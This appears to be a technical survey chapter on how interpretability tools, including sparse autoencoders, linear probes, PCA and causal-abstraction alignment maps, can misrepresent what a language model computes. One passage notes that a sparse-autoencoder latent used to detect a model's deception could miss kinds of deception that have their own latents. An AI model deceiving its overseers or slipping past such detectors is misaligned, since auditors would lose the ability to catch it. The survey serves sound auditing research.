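A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a learned list of vectors, called a dictionary, which is like a codebook except that each vector has an adjustable strength. With one vector for red and one for blue, it can represent the bright red light (4, 0) as 4 × red and the dim one (1, 0) as 1 × red, so two vectors preserve differences that required four codes with k-means. Each vector, together with its strength on a given input, is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent will track one recognisable property, but SAE training rewards some mergers.

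### How a sparse autoencoder works

An encoder computes the strengths, f, from an activation x. A decoder then multiplies each dictionary vector by its strength and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary vectors, and the ReLU keeps strengths from falling below zero. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

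The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. λ sets the balance between them. Some versions instead penalise the number of active latents or keep only the k largest strengths.

SAEs usually have many more latents than the activations have dimensions, because networks can represent more features (properties of the input) than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this superposition. It forces some features' directions to overlap, but the features seldom interfere much because few are active on any one input.

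Superposition can also merge inputs within the network itself. Suppose a layer stores two features in one number, as the first minus the second. If only one feature is active, the number's sign depends on which one it is. If both are active at equal strength, the number is 0, just as when neither is active, so no dictionary can distinguish those two cases.

### Absorption: gaps in a general latent

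Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1). Because "short" always starts with S, its activation is (1, 1). Dictionary vectors have length 1 here, because otherwise the SAE could lower the sparsity penalty by using longer vectors with smaller strengths.

Suppose one dictionary has a separate vector for each feature, (1, 0) and (0, 1). It represents "short" by activating both latents at strength 1, which gives a sparsity penalty of 2. A second dictionary replaces (0, 1) with (1, 1)/√2, which points along the sum of the two features. It represents "short" with that latent alone, at strength √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41.

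| Word | Activation | Honest strengths | Cost | Alternative strengths | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| "short" | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, √2 | 1.41 |
| "table" | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so training pushes the SAE toward the one with the lower sparsity penalty. An encoder can produce that dictionary's latent strengths by computing ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for the first latent and √2 × x₂ for the second. The first latent still looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it is 0 for "short", as it is for "table". An auditor who relies on that latent will think the model has merged "short" with words that don't start with S. The SAE as a whole has lost no information, because the second latent carries what is missing from the first.

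Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect absorption in *A is for Absorption*. Their proof doesn't fix the vectors' length, and without that constraint the sparsity penalty for representing both features falls from 2 to 1. They also trained small SAEs on artificial data. The SAE recovered the features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only with another. A milder form appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent then had a strength of 1.00 when its feature occurred alone and 0.67 when both occurred.

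The example of "short" comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. One of these SAEs has a latent that activates on most words starting with S but not on "short". Another latent activates on "short", "SHORT" and similar variants. Its vector points only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction.

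To test whether the model used the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent's vector, Chanin and colleagues prompted it to name the first letter of "short". Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. Removing it no longer had a significant effect once they had taken the "starts with S" component out of its vector. The model therefore still represented "short" as a word that starts with S, and the gap came from the SAE.

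"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. Absorption was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents. The paper's count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes over. No SAE's first-letter latents identified first letters as well as ordinary linear probes did. First letters are easy to check, but the same gaps could affect a latent used to detect deception, which would then miss any kind of deception that had its own latent.

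### Hedging: one latent for two correlated features

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied dictionaries too small for that. In one experiment, an SAE had a single latent for two features at right angles. The first feature was active on 25% of inputs, and the second was active only when the first was, on a fifth of those inputs. Ideally, the latent would have represented only the first feature, but it also included the second at about a quarter of the first's weight.

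A short calculation shows why. Let the latent's vector have length 1, with a component p along the first feature and q along the second, and ignore the sparsity penalty and the constants b. The smallest squared error this latent can achieve is q² when only the first feature is active, and 1 − 2pq when both are. These cases make up 20% and 5% of inputs, so the average error is

0.20 × q² + 0.05 × (1 − 2pq)

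A latent that represents only the first feature has q = 0 and an average error of 0.050. The average error is lowest, at about 0.038, when q is 0.24 times p, close to the quarter found in the experiment. Adding some of the second feature to the latent makes the reconstruction slightly worse on the common inputs but much better on the rare ones.

Hedging can also occur when neither feature implies the other. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent picks up a negative amount of the second. If they are positively correlated but can each occur alone, a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent the mixing. The penalty didn't help when one feature implied the other or when the two were negatively correlated, because the mixing in those cases doesn't make the latent activate more often.

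Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, trained it further, and compared it with a copy that had the same extra training but no new latents. If the old latents contained traces of the new latents' features, training with the new latents should remove those traces. In one example with a single added latent, the new latent activated on web-page code that loads style sheets. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction tracked "rel", an attribute that such code uses.

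In tests on Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, but no dictionary was free of it. An auditor who chooses a smaller dictionary to reduce absorption will therefore get more hedging.

"Matryoshka" SAEs have the same trade-off. They contain nested dictionaries, and the smaller, inner ones must reconstruct the activation on their own. This discourages gaps in general latents, but the inner dictionaries hedge more. Giving each inner dictionary about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several test scores but didn't eliminate either problem.

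### Splitting, and dictionaries that disagree

A property can also have one latent in a small dictionary and several in a larger one, which researchers call splitting. In one Gemma Scope SAE, one latent activates on words that start with a capital L and another on words that start with a lowercase l. This split is harmless if the auditor finds both latents. A linear classifier that uses both identifies words starting with L much better than either latent does alone.

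Larger dictionaries can also combine properties. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A large SAE might have nine, one for each combination, and represent the same square with one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger set, even if colour and shape are independent. No single latent in the larger SAE stands for "blue", so an auditor looking for one could wrongly conclude that the network ignores colour.

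Leask and colleagues tested whether larger SAEs only divide up what smaller ones contain. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Latents that resembled nothing in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so they contained information it had missed. Latents that closely resembled existing ones tended to make reconstruction worse because they duplicated information, and they worked better as replacements for the existing latents.

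A second SAE, trained on the dictionary vectors of the first, split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This suggests that the original latent wasn't a basic unit, though it doesn't prove that the network itself builds its representation of Einstein from those parts.

Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Even SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can learn substantially different latents, according to earlier work cited in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025). So if two inputs activate the same latents in one SAE, an auditor should check other SAEs before concluding that the network treats the inputs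 alike.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The error, x − x̂, contains whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. Researchers usually measure it by the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains, but a high share doesn't guarantee that the reconstruction preserves a particular distinction. For the toy representation (c, 0.001 × s), an SAE that reconstructs only colour explains 99.9999% of the variance but loses shape.

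In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the reconstruction error of SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation. If an SAE lacks a latent for some direction, the error contains whatever the activation has along that direction, and a linear map can predict that part of the error exactly. Linearly predictable error is therefore a sign of features that the SAE hasn't learned.

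The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. It predicted the size of the error better than its direction, explaining 70% to 95% of the variance in size. Larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same words in the same texts as smaller ones.

As dictionaries grew, the linearly predictable part shrank, but in the middle layers the non-linear part stayed about the same size for a given number of active latents. Engels and colleagues also tried a stronger encoder, which searches for the best latent strengths for each activation separately. It reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the non-linear part. They suspect that this part contains few ordinary features that still lack a latent. A new SAE trained on the non-linear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear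 part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are modest, so they support the suspicion but don't prove it.

The language model's predictions depended on both parts of the reconstruction error. Running the model on the reconstruction raised its loss, and adding back either part of the error reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. An auditor who studies only the latents therefore ignores information that the model uses.

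The texts used to train an SAE also affect what ends up in its error. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions, using layer 20 of the same Gemma 2 models. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs, and their error was smaller and less linearly predictable. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, while examples from a general SAE included latents for "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". A medical SAE has an advantage on medical text, but the result suggests that SAEs can learn part of what a general SAE leaves out.

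Even a very large dictionary can lack latents for things the model has learned. O'Neill and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them. The model still distinguished the other boroughs, perhaps through combinations of latents or in the part of the activation that the SAE didn't reconstruct.

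### Are latents better than activations for probing?

If latents correspond to the properties a model uses, a probe trained on them should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. Their main results come from Gemma 2 9B.

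Each SAE probe was a linear classifier fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average strengths differed most between the two classes. The alternatives, which used the original activations, were logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe), logistic regression after reducing the number of dimensions, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. This is fairer than comparing the best of many SAE probes with a single alternative, because if you try enough probes, some will do well by chance.

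| Condition | What changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Selected for 14 of 113 tasks; average performance fell slightly |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% of examples in one class | No meaningful average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
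| Different test data | 8 tasks with, for example, another language or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

A method that does best on validation data can still do worse than the alternatives on test data, so the 14 selections don't show that SAE probes were better on 14 tasks. In the harder conditions, SAE probes were selected for up to 40 tasks, but they still didn't improve average performance. They sometimes helped on individual tasks, but the researchers found no way to combine them with other probes for a consistent advantage.

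These results show that latents aren't a better starting point for probes, but they don't measure how much information an SAE loses. A probe limited to 128 latents can do badly because the distinction is spread over hundreds of other latents, because absorption keeps the relevant latents from firing on some inputs, or because the distinction is in the reconstruction error. Training one probe on the full reconstruction and another on the error would help separate these explanations.

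### New combinations of features

An SAE can also fail when familiar features occur in unfamiliar combinations. Suppose a model represents "French" as (1, 0) and "polite" as (0, 1), and every polite text in the SAE's training data is French. As with "short", the SAE learns the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2. A polite English text has the activation (0, 1). The best reconstruction without negative strengths is (0.5, 0.5), which wrongly includes "French" at half strength. A better encoder can't fix this, because the dictionary has no separate vector for "polite".

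In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied such failures using artificial data whose true features they knew. They trained SAEs on some combinations of features and tested them on others. For example, training might include the first feature with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. The SAEs did badly on the new combinations.

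The encoder was one possible cause of the failure, because it computes feature strengths with a fixed function learned from the training data. The researchers replaced it with FISTA, an algorithm that searches from scratch for a sparse set of strengths for each activation. This didn't close the gap when FISTA used the SAE's own dictionary, but with the true dictionary it recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale they tried. The main cause was therefore the SAEs' dictionaries, whose vectors pointed in substantially wrong directions. This agrees with Engels and colleagues' finding that a stronger encoder barely reduced the non-linear error.

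But learning a good dictionary is hard. An older method that uses FISTA during training found better dictionaries than SAEs in small problems, but it also failed when there were many features. Nobody has the true dictionary for a real language model to compare with. In Gemma 2 2B, using a learned dictionary to search for the feature strengths in each activation gave better probes than a standard SAE on all eight datasets. In the smaller Pythia-70M, this search was the only unsupervised method that beat probes on the original activations.

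The study also argues that ordinary linear probes are an unreliable alternative under superposition. It estimates that if 100 of a million possible features are active at once, a non-linear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear one needs about 20,000. Many language models have about 4,000 dimensions. These figures are only rough guides because they come from scaling formulas that leave out unknown constants. They are also for recovering every feature, while an auditor may need only one.

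### When one label describes many latents

An auditor may read the same description for two latents that respond to different things. People or language models usually label a latent with a short phrase after looking at the texts that activate it most. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted repeated labels in a public set of 722 latents that experts had described by hand. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared their label with at least one other latent. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 latents.

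Identifying one of 722 latents takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information. A label supplied 6.65 bits on average. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven latents.

Some of this repetition is unsurprising because the latents come from two models and many layers, and two layers can both represent plural nouns. But 46 of the 106 repeated labels occurred within a single layer. The experts also noted differences that the labels omitted. For example, one "plural nouns" latent activated in algebra and another in scientific texts. Most of the most common labels concern singular and plural words, so repetition may be less frequent in a broader sample. Labels written by language models may repeat more or less often than these, a question McCann leaves to future work.

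The usual test of a label doesn't detect the problem. A language model reads the label and a text, then predicts whether the latent activates on that text. "Plural nouns" can score well for all 101 latents because the label never has to distinguish one latent from another. McCann proposes a stricter test that uses two similar latents, with one text that activates only the first and another that activates only the second. A judge who has only the first latent's label must pick the text that activates that latent. If the label fits both latents equally well, the judge will be right about half the time.

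## What goes wrong when features are not linear?

Linear probes, linear erasure and sparse autoencoders all look for directions in the space of activations, so they suit a network that stores each property along its own direction. If a network stores a property in some other way, these tools may split it into pieces or miss it. An auditor may then wrongly conclude that the network merged a distinction when the tool did.

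### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

In its strict form, the linear representation hypothesis holds that every activation x is a sum

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where each vᵢ is a fixed direction that belongs to one feature, and aᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current input, which is usually zero. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, spell out what this implies. A linear map can read the strength of any feature, and adding or subtracting the feature's direction is enough to change it. In the toy representation (c, s), colour and shape behave like this, but the match property doesn't.

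A weaker form of the hypothesis lets a feature take up several dimensions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write it as

x = S₁f₁ + S₂f₂ + S₃f₃ + …

Here fᵢ is a list of coordinates instead of a single strength, and the columns of the matrix Sᵢ span the feature's subspace, such as a line or a plane. A feature that fits this form but needs more than one coordinate is multi-dimensional. A feature is strictly non-linear only if no subspace holds it separately from the other features.

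### Circles, curves and onions

In 2024, Joshua Engels and others reported that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. A linear reader can pick out Wednesday by measuring how far an activation extends in Wednesday's direction, which is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for the other days. But a straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so a linear reader that uses only this plane can pick out only runs of consecutive days. It can separate the weekend from the working week, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. Because the circle lies in a plane, it is a two-dimensional feature but not a strictly non-linear one.

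Bhalla and colleagues found more families of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote template sentences in which one value varied, such as a temperature or a colour, recorded the activations at layer 19, and plotted them along their main directions of variation. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness as a further dimension. They also moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The model's output probabilities changed smoothly along the way, so the arrangement affects the model's output.

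Bhalla and colleagues describe these families as outside the scope of the linear representation hypothesis, which is true only of its strict form. The weaker form allows them, because their own mathematical model places each family in a subspace of a few dimensions. The curvature still matters. Suppose a network stores a temperature t, from −1 to 1, as (t, t²). A linear reader can recover t from the first coordinate. But the midpoint between the coldest point, (−1, 1), and the hottest, (1, 1), is (0, 1), which doesn't represent any temperature. The network stores the mild temperature t = 0 as (0, 0).

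*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a strictly non-linear example. Róbert Csordás and others trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. In the resulting "onion" code, a vector's direction identifies a symbol and its order of magnitude gives the symbol's position. The network adds these vectors together, so its representation of a sequence has layers of different magnitudes.

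A simplified version has two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and stores the second symbol of a sequence at a tenth the size of the first.

| Sequence | Activation | First coordinate minus second |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) | 1.1 |
| AB | (1, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| BA | (0.1, 1) | −0.9 |
| BB | (0, 1.1) | −1.1 |

All four activations lie on one straight line, and the second symbol alternates A, B, A, B along it. A linear reader therefore cannot identify the second symbol in all four cases. A non-linear reader can, by subtracting 1 from the larger coordinate and checking which coordinate is then 0.1. The activation is still a sum, but both positions use the same directions, so no subspace contains the second symbol alone.

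It is unclear whether large language models contain anything like this. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation for a causal variable (a quantity the model computes and then uses). *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence that networks encode relevant information non-linearly. Its citations include the onion study, which used small networks, and a study of addition in language models, which Bhalla and colleagues count among the circular cases. These citations therefore don't establish a strict case in a large model.

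The lack of examples is also only weak evidence that none exist. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and several other tasks, and point out that all of them assumed a linear transformation would reveal the relevant variable if the network had one. But some codes that look non-linear turn out to be linear, as Othello-GPT's code for the board did.

### What eight codes do to a circle

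A tool that sorts activations into a fixed number of groups introduces error even when a feature lies on a simple circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1, and a codebook replaces each activation with the nearest of eight codes, at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on. Each code covers the arc within 22.5° of it. The distance between two points on the circle separated by an angle δ is 2 sin(δ/2). The error is largest at the edge of an arc, where δ is 22.5° (π/8) and the distance to the code is 2 sin(π/16) ≈ 0.39.

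The boundary between two arcs separates points that are close together. Points at 22° and 23° get different codes although they are only 0.02 apart, while points at 23° and 67° get the same code although they are 0.75 apart. An auditor who checked only the average error would miss this, because the eight codes explain about 95% of the variance.

Suppose the circle holds the months, with January at 0° and each month 30° after the last. The codebook merges February with March, May with June, August with September, and November with December. If all the codes turn by 15°, it instead merges January with February, April with May, July with August, and October with November. Both versions have the same average error, so training may produce either one. The network kept all twelve months apart, so both sets of mergers are mistakes. Refitting the codebook from different random starting points can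 reveal such mistakes, because a merger that changes between fits comes from the codebook, not the network.

Adding codes reduces the error slowly. With n codes the largest error is 2 sin(π/(2n)), so halving it takes about twice as many codes, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 315. Two continuous coordinates would describe the circle exactly.

### How sparse autoencoders tile a curve

A sparse autoencoder doesn't have to round activations like this. Four latents that point right, up, left and down can reproduce every point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at a time. But using more latents lowers the sparsity penalty. If neighbouring latents are an angle δ apart (in radians), the strengths needed to reproduce a point add up to tan(δ/2) / (δ/2) on average, which is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. Each added latent lowers the sum, but by less than the one before, because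 the sum can't fall below 1.

Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle. The latents "tiled" the circle, each active only on its own arc, and adding more latents kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens of them. The researchers worry that an SAE could use latents to tile common features instead of representing rare ones.

The paper treats SAE training as dividing N latents among features. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is the sum of pᵢ × Lᵢ(nᵢ), where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature with nᵢ latents. For a feature that is simply present or absent, one latent reduces the loss as far as possible. For a curved family, the loss may fall gradually, in proportion to n^(−β). Suppose the loss falls this way for every feature, and the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If β is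 smaller than α, the number of features that get any latents grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, an SAE with 1,000 times as many latents would represent only about 160 times as many features.

A single curved family can cause the problem. In one simulation, only the most common feature was curved, and an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. This could be one reason large dictionaries lack latents for things the model represents. But Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice, because nobody knows the true values of α and β. When the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped tiling early. If real features vary in strength like this, the problem may not arise.

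### Do sparse autoencoders keep a family together?

Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs on the families they had found in Llama 3.1 8B. In the ideal case, which they call capture, a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole family, with about as many latents as the family's subspace has dimensions. In shattering, each region of the family has its own latents. In dilution, many latents cover overlapping regions, and no small group can reconstruct the family.

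All these outcomes occurred on artificial data that combined 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Capture worked best when the SAE could use about four latents at a time. Unrelated groups of latents shared each shape when the SAE could use fewer, and the SAE diluted the shape when it could use many more.

For the language model, they trained SAEs of five designs and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each family, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only after they had added far more latents than the family had dimensions, so the SAEs had diluted the families. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Different latents responded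 to different days of the week.

An SAE that reconstructs activations well preserves the shape of a family, but only across many latents together. An auditor who finds one latent for Wednesday and another for Thursday learns that the SAE separates the two days, but not that the model places them next to each other. Changing one latent can push an activation off the curve, which may be why steering a model with single latents often works badly. Tiling could also explain why SAEs with different starting weights learn different latents, since many tilings fit the same circle equally well, as the two codebooks for the months did.

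Since the latents for a family are scattered through the dictionary, Bhalla and colleagues tried to regroup them automatically. Looking for latents with similar vectors doesn't work well, because latents that cover different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. The researchers used the pattern of which latents are active together. They set sᵢ to +1 if latent i is active on an input and −1 if it isn't, and fitted the Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnets:

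p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j once the model has accounted for all the others. If a fixed group of latents captures a family, its latents are active together and their links are positive. If the latents shatter the family, one tends to be active only when the others aren't, and their links are strongly negative. The method therefore groups latents with strong links of either sign.

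The researchers compared the Ising links with four other measures, using three latents each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the three families most clearly. The similarity of the latents' vectors and the correlation of their strengths failed to separate them. The test was small, and the researchers had selected the latents using known labels. In a search without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a new group that seems to track how uncertain a scientific measurement is, although nobody has an independent list of families to check it against.

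Bhalla and colleagues call this regrouping a workaround rather than a solution. Many latents respond to parts of several families, which makes the pattern of joint activity harder to interpret, and the groups can only be as good as the tiling they are built from.

### Features that account for little of the variance

A tool can also overlook a feature because the feature changes the activations only slightly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. It had to give two separate answers about each list:

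- **The easy feature** was the value of one particular input.
- **The hard feature** was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

The remaining inputs were noise. The hard feature extended the match property to four inputs, since changing any one of them changed the answer. After training, the network gave both answers with perfect accuracy on new lists.

The researchers then used linear regression, as an encoding probe does, to measure how much variance each feature explained in the layer just before the output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one, even though both played the same role at this layer, each determining one yes-or-no answer.

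This tenfold difference distorts several common analyses. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and researchers often plot only the first two. In this network, that plot shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two components and ran the rest of the network, it got the easy feature right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one. The hard feature needed at least four components.

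Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between a network's activations for each pair of inputs, then correlates these distances with those from another network. If one feature has ten times the variance of another, it contributes ten times as much to the squared distances, so it dominates the comparison. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained on only the easy feature and very different from one trained on only the hard feature. Some networks trained on hard features even looked more similar to networks that computed easy features from the same inputs than to copies trained on exactly the same tasks.

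The hard feature is a non-linear function of the input, but it must have been linearly readable at the layer examined, because the network's final step, which follows that layer, is linear. A linear probe trained on that feature would find it. The risk of missing it is greatest for tools that search without labels, because they tend to find whatever varies most. Lampinen and colleagues point out that these tools include sparse autoencoders.

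The network used the hard feature despite its low variance. Shifting the activations along that direction changed the network's output for the hard feature, and only extremely large shifts also changed its output for the easy one. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy feature did.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which produce different activations. For instance, it can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on by combining "at least one" with "not both", or "only the first" with "only the second". When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted all the variance related to its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

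Features present in 10% of the training data also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. But the bias can favour harder features. In images of single coloured objects, ResNets represented shape most strongly, although they learned colour more easily. With Adam, a common training method, and moderate dropout, the simple network slightly favoured the hard feature. An auditor therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming it always has the same direction.

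### Flexible maps can find almost any algorithm

If linear tools can miss features, an obvious response is to use non-linear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what can go wrong with this in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The algorithm has an intermediate variable, and the researcher looks for something in the network that plays the same role:

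1. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and store their activations at one layer.
2. Apply an alignment map to both. This is a reversible function that rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variable.
3. Replace those numbers in the base's list with the ones from the source's list.
4. Reverse the map and run the rest of the network on the result.
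5. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives when its variable takes the source's value.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which the two agree. Researchers usually restrict the map to rotations and train it to maximize this accuracy. The restriction amounts to assuming the linear representation hypothesis. A rotation can't isolate the second symbol in the onion code, because no subspace contains it.

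Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, a perfect map exists between essentially any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that the map from inputs to activations is injective at every layer, meaning that different inputs always give different activations, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it. Injectivity lets a flexible enough map between algorithm and network work like a lookup table. After the swap, the list of numbers is usually a combination that no real input produces, so the reversed map can send it to any activation that gives the desired output. Language models are injective, which helps to make this test meaningless.

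Their experiments show that computers can find such maps in practice. In one, a small network received four groups of numbers and had to decide whether the first two groups were equal and the last two were equal, or neither pair was. With rotations, the accuracy for algorithms that compute these equalities fell substantially at the third layer, as if the variables had become harder to find. With non-linear maps, it was almost perfect at every layer. With the most complex map, accuracy exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights. But for an algorithm that first copies one of the groups, accuracy stayed near 50% with every map, which the researchers suspect was because the non-linear map was too small.

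They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect even for models with random weights. A network that has learned nothing can't be carrying out the algorithm, so the map must supply the computation.

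Linear maps can miss features that a network uses, while flexible maps can find features that it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. The dispute over simple and strong probes raised the same problem.

### Limits, new data and untrained networks

One reply is to limit the map. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps when there is reason to believe that the feature is linear, but a limited map can also be non-linear. To test for an onion code, a researcher could use a map that only peels off layers of different sizes. To test for a circle, they could use a map that only converts two coordinates into an angle. These maps have few adjustable numbers, so they have little capacity to add an algorithm that the network doesn't use. However, the researcher has to guess the form of the code in advance.

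Tests that use linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine adding a unit to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but isn't connected to anything later in the model. Suppose this unit is g = −3 for a man and +3 for a woman, and another direction, n, makes the next verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. For "the man" the pair (g, n) is (−3, −1), and for "the woman" it is (3, −1). A rotation by 45° gives the new coordinates (g + n)/√2 and (g − n)/√2. If we replace only the first coordinate for "the man" with its value for "the woman" and rotate back, we get g = 0 and n = 2, so the model writes "are" instead of "is". The test suggests that gender controls the number of the verb, although the model never uses the gender unit.

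The study reports that alignment searches with linear maps find such spurious links in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. It also cites a reply by Zhengxuan Wu and others to earlier criticism of this kind. They argue that using directions the rest of the network ignores doesn't necessarily make an intervention wrong. Even if they are right, the intervention in this example creates a connection that the network doesn't have.

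Another reply is to test the map on new data, because the proof shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited sample or that it will work on other inputs. An ordinary random split is too weak, since the maps that aligned untrained models passed a test on held-out sentences. The test set should contain names or values that never occur in training. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with none of the same names, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation and prediction are the most useful way to approach such questions. Even a strict split wouldn't reveal the problem in the gender example, because the added unit would work just as well for new nouns.

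The remaining safeguard is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, much as control tasks test what a probe can learn by itself. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect throughout training, including before the first step, so its success is not evidence of what the model learned. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's. Sutter and colleagues say this might lead one to favour the linear hypothesis, but they can't formally justify that inference. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too.

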